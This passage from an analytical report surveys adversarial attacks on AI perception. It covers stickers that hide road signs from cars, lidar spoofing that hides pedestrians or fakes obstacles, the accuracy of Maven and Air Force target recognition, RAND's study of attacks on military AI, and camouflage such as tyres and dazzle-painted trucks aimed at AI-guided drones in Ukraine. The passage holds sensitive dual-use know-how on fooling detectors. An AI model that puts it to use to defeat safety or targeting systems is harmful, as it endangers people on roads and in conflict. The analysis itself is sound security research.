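This estimate multiplies the chances for each part of the approach as if they were independent. A sticker that works at 12 metres may well work at 11 too, which would make the true figure higher. Results also seem to have been linked in the car tests, where two combinations worked in every run and 28 never worked. If every combination had had the same 7% chance in each run, the six successful runs would probably have been spread over several combinations. Success therefore seems to have depended mostly on how well the attack matched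 the car, and much less on chance during the drive.

A slower car has more chances to detect a sign. Suppose a car needs one second to register a sign that it can see from 30 metres. At 5 mph it gets about 13 chances, and an attack that works 80% of the time on each would hide the sign in about 5% of approaches. At 35 mph it gets only two, and the same attack would succeed in about 65% of approaches. The slow car park test therefore favoured the cars, at least those that remember a sign once they have detected it.

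Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without a memory resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had one. Wang and colleagues could not look inside the systems to find out why. They also tested only attacks that hide signs, so the low success rate is not evidence that these cars would reject a fake sign. A memory makes fake-sign attacks easier.

Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for a detector's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time yet had no effect on the complete system, which also tracked objects and planned the route. But it also cites an attack in which patches on the road made a lane-keeping system steer out of its lane before a driver could have reacted.

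### False returns in lidar

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the reflection. If the pulse returns after time $t$, the object is at a distance of $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so a return after 100 nanoseconds means an object 15 metres away. Measurements in many directions form a cloud of points, which a detector searches for the shapes of cars and people.

The sensor may also accept laser light from an attacker. A false return adds a point where there is nothing, and enough of them in the right places look like a car. False returns can also drown out the real ones, scattering a pedestrian's points until no shape remains. The attacker must know when the sensor will fire to create a convincing fake car, but not to scatter points.

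Nearly all early research on lidar spoofing used one older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models. Many newer ones randomly vary the timing of their pulses, a feature introduced to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. Attackers then cannot predict the next pulse, so the fake points they inject land at the wrong distances, with a typical error of 1.5 metres on one model and 110 metres on another. The researchers measured fake points on seven sensors and could place a pattern of their choice only on the VLP-16.

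The researchers fed these measured errors into simulated scenes to see whether detectors would still report a fake car. The results below are for one detector design trained on five lidar datasets. The last column averages over the timing patterns of five sensors.

| Training data | Fake car accepted, regular timing | Fake car accepted, random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
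| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

Random timing blocked most fake cars for some versions of the detector and none for another. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data could recognise a car from as few as ten points, so even a badly scattered fake could fool them. The same sensitivity made them better at detecting real cars that an attacker tried to hide. A buyer who chose the detector most resistant to fake objects would probably get one that is worse at detecting real cars during a hiding attack.

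Random timing gave less protection against attacks that hide objects. In simulation, a car running Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, drove at 40 km/h towards a parked car. When the attack began at least 18 metres from the parked car, the moving car crashed in all ten runs with each of three sensors, two older ones and a newer one with random timing. When the attack began at 10 metres, the car crashed in at most one run in ten.

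A fourth sensor marked its pulses with a kind of fingerprint and ignored most returns without it. No crashes occurred with that sensor, even though the attack could still make the detector miss the parked car up to 32% of the time. The software probably made up for the missed detections by tracking the parked car from frame to frame.

### Lidar attacks at 60 km/h

In these tests the sensor stood still and the attacker was at most 10 metres away. That left open whether the attack would work against a moving car, because the attacker has to keep hitting a small, distant target. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which Sato's group presented in 2025, reports tests of this on a closed road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof past a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, while roadside equipment attacked the lidar from up to 110 metres away.

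The table gives results at 60 km/h for two newer sensors, the second of which uses pulse fingerprints. The last row shows how often the detector found the pedestrian with the second sensor when there was no attack.

| Distance to the pedestrian | 50–70 m | 40–50 m | 30–40 m | 20–30 m | 10–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, sensor without fingerprints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| Hidden, sensor with fingerprints | 100% | 100% | 87% | 50% | 72% |
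| Detected with fingerprints, no attack | 100% | 70% | 49–53% | 49–53% | 50% |

Speed did not weaken the attack. On the first sensor, the pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The fingerprints that had prevented every simulated crash no longer stopped the attack at long range, because the researchers had developed a version that largely evaded them. They had published a preliminary account of this version in 2024, the year they presented the comparison of nine sensors.

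The fingerprints still helped at closer range. If the car detects the pedestrian at 40 metres, it has about 1.2 seconds to react and can still stop. But the 50% figure for 20 to 30 metres overstates the attack's effect, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance without an attack. If "hidden" means that the detector returned no box, the attack may have added nothing.

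No computer drove the car in the 60 km/h tests. To test automated driving, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle with an older lidar and Autoware, a freely available driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These tests show that false returns can control what a complete vehicle does, but this one was much simpler than a commercial robotaxi, whose maker may have added protections of its own.

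The road test used expensive equipment, and its method assumed a straight, flat road. A later overview in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes false returns as hard to sustain against moving vehicles. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that a cruder method, using ordinary mirrors and no electronics, made Autoware miss real objects and see false ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reviews existing protections and concludes that none reliably prevents serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. But a flood of false returns leaves a conspicuous pattern of random points, so a car could at least detect it and slow down, as Sato and colleagues recommend.

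### Whether a second sensor helps

A car with a camera and a lidar might still detect a pedestrian after one of them fails, but how much this helps depends on how the car combines their outputs. Suppose the lidar misses 96% of pedestrians under attack and the camera misses 10%. If their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor detects someone misses 9.6% of pedestrians, while a car that brakes only when both do misses 96.4%. The first rule also makes it easier to cause false braking, because an attacker has to fake an object for only one sensor. The errors may not be independent, since an attacker can wait until night, when the camera misses more pedestrians.

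Real systems use more complicated rules, and often give one sensor more weight than the others. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, hiding an object leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the combined result and the attack continues without long breaks. This suggests that giving the camera enough weight could prevent the crash. Sato and colleagues agree that other kinds of sensor could help, but consider them far from sufficient at present because the most automated vehicles rely so heavily on lidar. They add that each extra sensor could also be attacked.

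The best recent evidence in favour comes from a different task, in which vehicles use lidar to work out where they are. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives the vehicle a false position. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in cities and indoors, where there are many landmarks to match, but this one worked there. The researchers detected the attack and corrected much of the error by comparing the lidar's estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors, which measure acceleration and turning and do not depend on light from outside. The result does not carry over to object detection, because motion sensors cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian.

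In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou and Wu (2026) tested object detection by simulating eight kinds of interference with camera images and three with radar data. Current systems withstood some clearly better than others, and Zhou and Wu concluded that combining sensors does not by itself make a system robust. They recommend that a system estimate each sensor's current reliability and check whether the sensors agree. They altered recorded data, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a range of commercial vehicles, as Wang and colleagues did for signs.

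### Why one discount would mislead

The cases in the table give very different factors for turning laboratory results into forecasts for real products.

| Test | Access | Equipment | Success | What blocked the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, Eykholt and colleagues | White-box | Researchers' own classifiers | 67–100% of images of a stop sign | Some viewing angles |
| Hidden signs, Wang and colleagues | Transfer | Four cars on sale | 2 of 30 combinations | Partly sign memory, otherwise unknown |
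| Hidden car, Sato and colleagues | None to the detector | Measurements from commercial lidars, simulated drive | 10 of 10 crashes, or 0 of 10 with fingerprints | Pulse fingerprints |
| Hidden pedestrian at 60 km/h, Sato and colleagues | None to the detector, some knowledge of the fingerprinting sensor | Commercial lidars, human driver | At least 96% down to 20 m, or 100% down to 40 m with fingerprints | Pulse fingerprints at close range |

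For road signs, the published transfer attacks had an average success rate of 51.6%, against 6.7% on the cars, which suggests dividing laboratory results by about eight. Much of that drop comes from measuring success over a whole approach to the sign instead of frame by frame. On six academic detectors, Wang and colleagues found that the attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames but, by the formula for a whole approach, would succeed in only 12.6% of approaches. The change of measure therefore accounts for a factor of about three, and the step from academic detectors to cars for a factor of about two. This split is rough because the formula assumed normal road speeds, while the cars moved at 5 mph.

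Dividing by eight would also have given poor forecasts for the individual attacks. It gives about 11% for FTE, which never worked, and 2% for RP2, which worked in one of ten combinations. It would have been badly wrong for lidar, where the attack worked almost as well on a car at 60 km/h as on a stationary sensor, and where a defence that seemed complete in simulation had become only partial within about a year.

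For an attacker who can test several methods and keep the best one, the success rate was 20%, three times the 6.7% average, because one of the five functions that Wang and colleagues tested had at least one attack that worked every time. With only five functions, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The search took only a little over two hours of driving per car.

The drone planner's opponent can search for a working attack in the same way, using nets and paint instead of stickers. The attacks on the cars either had no effect or disabled the function completely, so the planner needs to estimate the probability that some available trick works on the detector in use.

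## American military target recognition and the feasibility of attacking it

Two American military systems for recognising targets lost much of their accuracy without any known attack. One was an experimental Air Force programme for finding missiles, and the other was Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding military objects in images. In 2022 RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published a study of how much damage deliberate attacks could do to such systems. It concluded that attacks meant to hide objects were less of a risk than academic papers implied.

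### The Air Force's missile detector

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of the missile program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well at first, when the sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

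The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence in its answers, not an Air Force estimate or a result from an earlier test. Simpson gave no exact accuracy for the first sensor, so nobody can calculate how many points the program lost. The drop cannot be attributed to the viewing angle alone, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed.

The gap between confidence and accuracy is the more useful result. The crudest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's average confidence, which would have given a planner an estimate of about 90%, about 65 points too high. However, the Air Force knew about the new sensor and angle beforehand, so a forecaster with a list of the training images could have warned that the model might perform poorly.

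Simpson blamed the training data. A car company that lacks pictures of pedestrians from a certain angle can send out a car to film more, but an air force can't do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. Military developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images.

### Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to have software search drone video that nobody had time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two things now called Maven, the target recognition models and the Maven Smart System. Soldiers use the Maven Smart System, map-based software built by Palantir, to see what the models have found and to plan strikes.

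The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, and later accounts give them slightly differently. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, reports that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes the 60% as a test result for "objects" in general and adds that the humans in the comparison worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In 2026 the Air Force Times attributed the numbers to Pentagon data and gave "below 30%" for bad weather or poor visibility of any kind.

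None of these accounts gives the number of images or the analysts' score in snow. If the analysts' accuracy also fell to 50% in snow, much of Maven's loss would be due to harder images, and retraining could recover only part of it.

Other figures cover different places and tasks. A 2017 article reposted by UAS Vision describes Maven's first trial, in which the software labelled objects in video from a small drone. The rest come from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, as reported in two reviews, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and *Point, click, destroy*.

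| Setting | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People, cars and buildings in drone video, Middle East, 2017 | About 60% correct a few days into the trial, about 80% just over a week into it | UAS Vision |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Tanks in several kinds of imagery, reported in 2024 | About 60%, or 30% in snow | York |
| Models from Afghanistan used in the Philippines | 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | *Point, click, destroy* |

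These results do not show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024, since picking out cars in video from one drone is probably easier than identifying tanks in many kinds of imagery. The figures are also not comparable, because the Somali figure measures wrong detections and the tank figure probably measures tanks found.

Snow halved Maven's accuracy, and the move to the Philippines cut it by slightly more than half. A similar loss would take our planner's drone from 85% accuracy to about 40%. But journalists and authors tend to report striking failures, so an ordinary change of season or region may reduce accuracy less.

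According to *Point, click, destroy*, training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and in 2021–22 the developers narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. Even those had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

Newer public figures mostly measure speed and use. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency that runs Maven's image models, said that the models' delay in processing images had improved by 80% in a year, and he called that speed the best measure of a year's progress. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the system had over 100,000 users by September 2026. None of these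 figures measures the share of tanks that the models find. Image models have improved a great deal since 2024, so 60% is probably too low for today's Maven, but no public test seems to show by how much. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

Strike outcomes can't fill this gap. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. Helicopters attacked it and killed two men. A survivor said the men were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't show who was inside. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate.

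### RAND's scenario

The RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical American force that searches for a valuable enemy object with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio. AI goes through the data because people can look at only a small part of it, and people then check what the AI has flagged. The enemy wants the AI never to flag its object.

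The researchers assumed that the enemy could not alter data inside American networks, because an enemy with that access could do worse damage. Under this assumption, the enemy has to change the object itself or the signals it gives off. The researchers left out decoys because they lacked time and their sponsor preferred to study hiding. Their conclusion about risk therefore covers only missed objects, and decoys such as plywood tanks could still overwhelm the people who check the AI's results.

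### What secrecy protects

An attacker needs some knowledge of the model, and Zhang and colleagues tested how much each piece is worth. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures described earlier, and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. This method takes a single step instead of many:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(h(x),y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, and its sign indicates whether to raise or lower each colour value. Attackers who didn't have the model computed the gradient on a substitute model they had trained themselves.

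| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Accuracy without an attack was 73%, so keeping everything secret from the attacker saved only ten points of accuracy. This weakens the study's headline conclusion that attacks are hard partly because they require a lot of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the uninformed attacker did so well because both sides took their pictures from the same uniform collection. But when they blurred the attacker's training pictures to make the two sets less alike, accuracy rose only to 20%.

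The attacks in this test changed every pixel of a picture file, and the network was much weaker than current ones. Attacks computed on other models did far worse against commercial cars, with two of 30 combinations working. The value of secrecy for a military detector could lie anywhere between these results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon measure it on its own models.

They also tried two defences. In one, the developer splits the training data among several models, fields one and keeps the others as replacements in case the enemy steals it. With the data split three ways, accuracy under the uninformed attack was 10–12%, lower than the 18% of a single model trained on everything. The other defence, scrambling the pixels before the model saw them, made attacks much less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20%.

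### Patterns and reflectors seen from above

For the camera test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with forest and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They put printed patches, colourful patterns designed by computer to confuse a detector, on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. The attacker had white-box access to all three detectors. For radar, they simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. A reflector one foot wide can appear brighter than the objects next to it.

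| Test | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Patches added to picture files | Not given | Almost nothing detected |
| Printed patches, drone below about 100 feet | Jeep located in most frames | Jeep located wrongly, for example as two objects |
| Printed patches, drone higher | Jeep located in most frames | No effect |
| Simulated reflectors on vehicles | mAP 0.57 | mAP 0.32 |
| The same, after retraining | Not given | mAP 0.56 |

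The study gives no percentages for the printed patches, so its most relevant experiment is the hardest to use in a forecast. The detectors were also poorly suited to the task. Two were trained on satellite images of towns, none had a class for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without patches.

Still, the limit of about 100 feet makes sense. If a camera with an image $N$ pixels wide and a field of view $\theta$ looks straight down from a height $d$, a patch of width $w$ covers

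$$n=\frac{wN}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels. Take an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 70-degree lens, which is typical of a small drone. A one-metre patch covers about 46 pixels from 30 metres up, but only 11 from 120 metres. The fine pattern has blurred by then, while a four-metre Jeep still covers 46 pixels and is easy enough to find.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches would have to be the size of football fields to work at military distances. That estimate seems to assume a similar lens. With a 7-degree zoom lens, the one-metre patch covers 131 pixels from 120 metres, more than it did at 30 metres in the example above. A detector's protection therefore comes from recognising vehicles in coarse images rather than from height alone, and the researchers recommend a model that works at the smallest possible scale.

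They also argue that a patch would fail on a moving vehicle even if it worked in 99% of frames. At 30 frames per second, the detector would still be right once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough for good software to follow the vehicle. As they note, this assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but neighbouring frames of the same patch look nearly identical. The software would also have to distinguish that one correct box from false alarms.

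A surveillance aircraft can wait 3.3 seconds, but an attack drone may not have that long. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers the last 30 metres in two seconds, or 60 frames. Even if errors are independent from frame to frame, the chance of at least one correct frame is $1-0.99^{60}$, about 45%. The drone might still hit the truck if it remembers where the truck was. A printed pattern is so a minor concern for our planner when the drone searches at 800 metres and a larger one during its final approach.

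Reflectors worked better at first, cutting the radar detector's mAP by 25 points, and retraining restored nearly all of it. But the researchers tested the retrained model on the same kind of reflector in the same position, at the centre of the vehicle. An opponent could move the reflector or use a larger one, and the researchers expect that big enough reflectors could hide a scene completely. They consider reflectors a poor choice because bright spots attract attention. When they scattered reflectors at random, mAP stayed at 0.57, so the detector apparently did not mistake many of them for vehicles, and a bare reflector would probably make a poor decoy against this model.

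### The comparison with ordinary methods

The claim that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective rests mainly on the study's audio tests. Zhang and colleagues took Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers and measured how often a program recognised who was talking:

| Change to the recording | Speaker recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Noise computed by an attack program | 70% |
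| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The crude methods beat the attack program, but the comparison was unfair. The program's inventors designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words, and the researchers confirmed that it could do so every time. They then scored it against speaker recognition instead. An attack designed for speaker recognition might have done much better, although the researchers also found that the computed noise stopped working when they played it through the air.

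The researchers argue for ordinary camouflage against cameras on grounds of cost and convenience, but they did not measure how well nets, paint or foliage hide a vehicle from a detector. For radar, they point out that a transmitter sending false signals could fool people as well as AI, so an enemy who has one gains little from a trick that fools only the AI.

Experience in Ukraine suggests that camouflage works against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds partly autonomous drones, told the Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's impression, with no count to support it. If he is right, ordinary camouflage degrades target recognition as much as snow degraded Maven's, and the enemy can use it without a copy of the model or a programmer.

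### Which premises still hold

Lack of expertise is less of a barrier than it was in 2022. AI agents can break some published defences for a few dollars per defence, as described earlier, so a small team can now have an agent compute a pattern and improve it overnight. The team still has to print the pattern, put it on a truck and film it from the air in different weather, and these steps have not become much cheaper.

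Public models make it easier to build a good stand-in. Anyone can download large image encoders such as DINOv3, and if a supplier builds a detector on one, any opponent who guesses which one knows much of the detector's inner workings. RAND's test included stand-ins that shared the target's design but none that shared its parameters, so the small differences it found between levels of access may understate this risk. The Pentagon does not say which base models Maven uses. Whitworth said that soldiers could train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months, which probably means adapting an existing one.

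Distance still protects high-flying surveillance from adversarial patterns, as long as its models can work with coarse images, but small attack drones get close enough for a pattern to affect their models.

The argument that combining sensors protects against attack has become stronger for large systems. A pattern printed to fool a camera does not change what a radar receives, and CSIS reports that one American command's Maven software drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The argument hardly applies to cheap systems, such as a drone whose only sensor is a camera.

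Majority voting among several sensors gives limited protection. Suppose three sensors each miss 20% of trucks, with independent errors, and the system reports a truck when at least two detect it. The system misses about 10% of trucks. If a pattern keeps the camera from detecting the truck, both remaining sensors must detect it, and the system misses 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a combined system, but they warn against simple voting. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although it had lidar, radar and a camera. Its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded her earlier path each time, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

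Human review is a weak safeguard against hidden objects. People check what the AI flags, so they never review a hidden truck that it misses. They may not check flagged objects closely either. Kraus recounts that an officer in Manson's book describes approving the algorithm's results in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

RAND's last premise is that the defender can quickly fix a known weakness. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it takes days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to distribute new software and weeks to train people. This fits Maven's first trial, in which a handful of updates raised accuracy by 20 points within about a week. Field training may now be even faster. The researchers also say that an attack works only once after the defender discovers it. This is true of the exact pattern at most, because an opponent with an AI agent can compute another one against the updated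 model.

They don't estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, which they say depends on luck and on how often people make spot checks. For our planner, noticing the attack may be the longest part of the time to fix, because if the drone stops finding trucks, its operators may at first conclude that the trucks have left.

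## Camouflage against AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Since 2023, Russia has laid tyres on its bombers and painted fake aircraft on its airfields and stripes on its supply trucks, apparently to make automatic targeting fail. The dates of these measures are fairly clear, but their effects are unclear because neither army has published how often drones find or hit camouflaged targets. Experiments from 2026 give a rough idea of the possible effects. In one, camouflage cut a military vehicle detector's score by about a third, and retraining recovered less than half of the loss.

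### Tyres on bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and body of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had already attacked many times. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that Russia more likely used the tyres to confuse missiles that compare the view from their camera with stored pictures of targets, though some observers took them for improvised armour. Around the time of the image, Ukraine had begun using a land-attack version of the Neptune missile, which is said to carry an infrared camera.

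In the simplest form of such matching, the missile's computer calculates the correlation $r$ between the stored picture and the view, where 1 is a perfect match. If something unrelated, with similar average brightness and contrast, hides a share $s$ of the aircraft, the result is about

$$r = 1-s.$$

Covering 30% of the bomber's surface with tyres would lower the match score to 0.7, and a missile that requires 0.8 would reject the bomber as a target. Real missiles use more sophisticated methods, but the example shows why Russia could try tyres without knowing anything about the missile's software.

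Trained detectors apparently have the same weakness. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, the transcript of a September 2024 discussion, Schuyler Moore says that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The War Zone took her remark as confirmation of why Russia puts tyres on its planes, but she didn't mention Russia in her example or say how often the models failed. The War Zone's earlier report, *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, had called the effect of the tyres unknown, and no later figure shows how well they work.

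SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that tyres did not protect aircraft during Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases, but attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the raid. Remote pilots steered many of the drones, and a person can still recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

Russia also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), airpower analyst Justin Bronk says the outlines were probably false targets for attack drones with simple image recognition. If so, Russia was trying to cause false detections as well as missed ones.

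Some models are updated only twice a year. Moore said that if developers spend six months teaching a model to cope with tyres on the wings, the opponent can put something else there the next day. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models for Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. Moore wanted soldiers to label new images and retrain models themselves, without an engineer beside them. About 100 companies had offered tools for this, and Central Command was about to test five. The soldiers were to grade the tools on ease of use, so the test was not designed to measure how much accuracy a quick update restores.

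### Striped trucks

In spring 2026, Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000, against supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front. According to RFE/RL, AI can flag an object in the drone's video, and once an operator selects it, the drone attacks without further steering. One operator could therefore supervise several drones.

The first striped trucks appeared within about three months. UNITED24 Media cites a report of 30 May about a KamAZ truck with black and white stripes. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reposted France 24 article, says pro-Russian bloggers had been describing such trucks since late May and claimed the paint was meant to deceive drones that track targets automatically. People call it dazzle paint, after the First World War patterns that made it hard for submarine crews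 to judge a ship's course and speed.

By 1 June there were two patterns. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes straight stripes on some trucks and curved, leaf-like shapes on others, in both cases even on the wheels. RFE/RL suggested that the curved pattern might have evolved from the striped one, but Russian units may have tried two designs at once. They are unlikely to have been responding to a retrained model, because Ukraine would have had to collect images and update its drones, and Russia to notice and repaint, all within days.

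Later reports describe other measures. In September, Militarnyi's *Russians Patent Armored Tractor with Turret and Thermal Signature Protection* (2026) described a patent for a heavy truck with protection against thermal cameras, which paint alone may not fool. The patent doesn't show that such trucks are in use. On 8 November, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported fake air-defence teams along roads in occupied territory. Mannequins could fool a human operator as easily as a detector, so we can infer little from them about the drones' models.

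It is hard to estimate from these dates how long the countermeasure took to develop. The stripes appeared at most three months after the Hornet, but Ukraine was already using other drones with AI. A photograph of one truck also does not show that the paint was widely used or that it worked.

### Why paint can work without access to the model

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns for itself which colours, textures and patterns go with each label. If nearly every military truck in the training images is dark green, the detector will rely partly on that colour to identify military trucks.

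Suppose a very simple detector adds 0.4 to its score for dark green paint, 0.3 for a boxy outline and 0.2 for large wheels, and reports a military truck at 0.6 or more. A dark green truck with all three features scores 0.9. If the same truck is painted in stripes, it loses the 0.4 for colour, scores 0.5 and is not reported. The painters don't need to know these numbers, because anyone who has seen the trucks can guess that colour affects the score.

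Faint pixel changes work best when the attacker has the model or a good copy of it. Repainting a truck greatly changes almost every visible part of it, which can remove a cue the model uses to recognize the truck, even if the attacker hasn't searched for a pattern that fools the model.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would remedy this, but it would also flag some civilian lorries on the same roads, because a white one with the same outline and wheels would also score 0.5. De Cubber points out that military detectors have to stay narrow for this reason, so that one trained on military buses does not extend the label to school buses. A detector that is better at ignoring civilian vehicles may therefore be easier to fool with new paint.

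An unfamiliar pattern does not always work, though. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a German study, simulated camouflage clothing on computer-generated people. Against new backgrounds, a detector still scored an average precision of 0.86 to 0.89 on people wearing random patterns. Patterns in the same colours but optimised against the detector lowered this to between 0.38 and 0.51. People in training photographs wear all sorts of clothes, so detectors have probably learned to ignore clothing. Army trucks vary much less, so stripes may reduce detection accuracy more, but a model also trained on civilian trucks in many colours may cope better than the experts expect.

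### What stripes show to people

Newdick's main objection is that people can spot a striped truck far more easily than a green one. He therefore thinks the paint is useful mainly where no Ukrainian is watching, either directly or through a camera.

How well striped paint hides a truck can depend on how many drones each person watches. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the AI finds 85% of green trucks and 50% of striped ones, while a person constantly watching one drone's video finds 50% of green trucks and 80% of striped ones. If their errors are independent, together they find 92.5% of green trucks and 90% of striped ones, so the paint makes little difference. If the person instead watches ten drones and is a tenth as likely to spot a truck on each, together they find 86% of green trucks but only 54% of striped ones.

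So the paint becomes more useful as each operator handles more drones. Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly the drones remotely but expects AI to take over more of the work. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology body, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, but that rule does not help find trucks that nobody has noticed.

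Newdick also suggests that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a detector could treat any striped vehicle as Russian, and the paint would then be worse for the truck than no camouflage.

### How long a pattern lasts

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, expects each pattern to work for only a short time. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (Radionavigation Lab, 2026), a summary from his own laboratory, he says that developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Russia could then change the pattern, and they would have to retrain it again. Newdick adds that nobody knows how hard it would be to train a model to cope with an unlimited number of patterns.

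Édouard Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, makes a similar argument about false targets. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), he writes that a decoy may work when a system first encounters it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. He says that the effect of decoys on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it.

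Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russia is "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting, but would not give details. No public source gives the number of images Ukraine used, the time between the appearance of a new pattern and a working update, or the share of striped trucks that drones found before and after an update. Ukraine has good reason to keep these figures secret, because Russia could use them to decide when to repaint.

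Even Ukraine may not have good figures. If a detector found 80% of plain trucks and 60% of striped ones, Ukraine would need about 80 encounters with each kind to have a four-in-five chance of seeing a clear difference. Pictures of burnt-out striped trucks would prove only that the paint sometimes fails, so Ukraine would also need to know which trucks the drone missed, for instance by having people watch all the video from a second drone.

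### Camouflaged military vehicles in photographs

The best public measurements come from TNO, a Dutch research institute. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles to train a detector to distinguish 15 types. They tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of the types under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor.

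An AI image editor added camouflage to the original training photographs, producing 1,080 new images for retraining the detector. The best results came when these images made up a quarter of the training data. The scores are mAP on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs.

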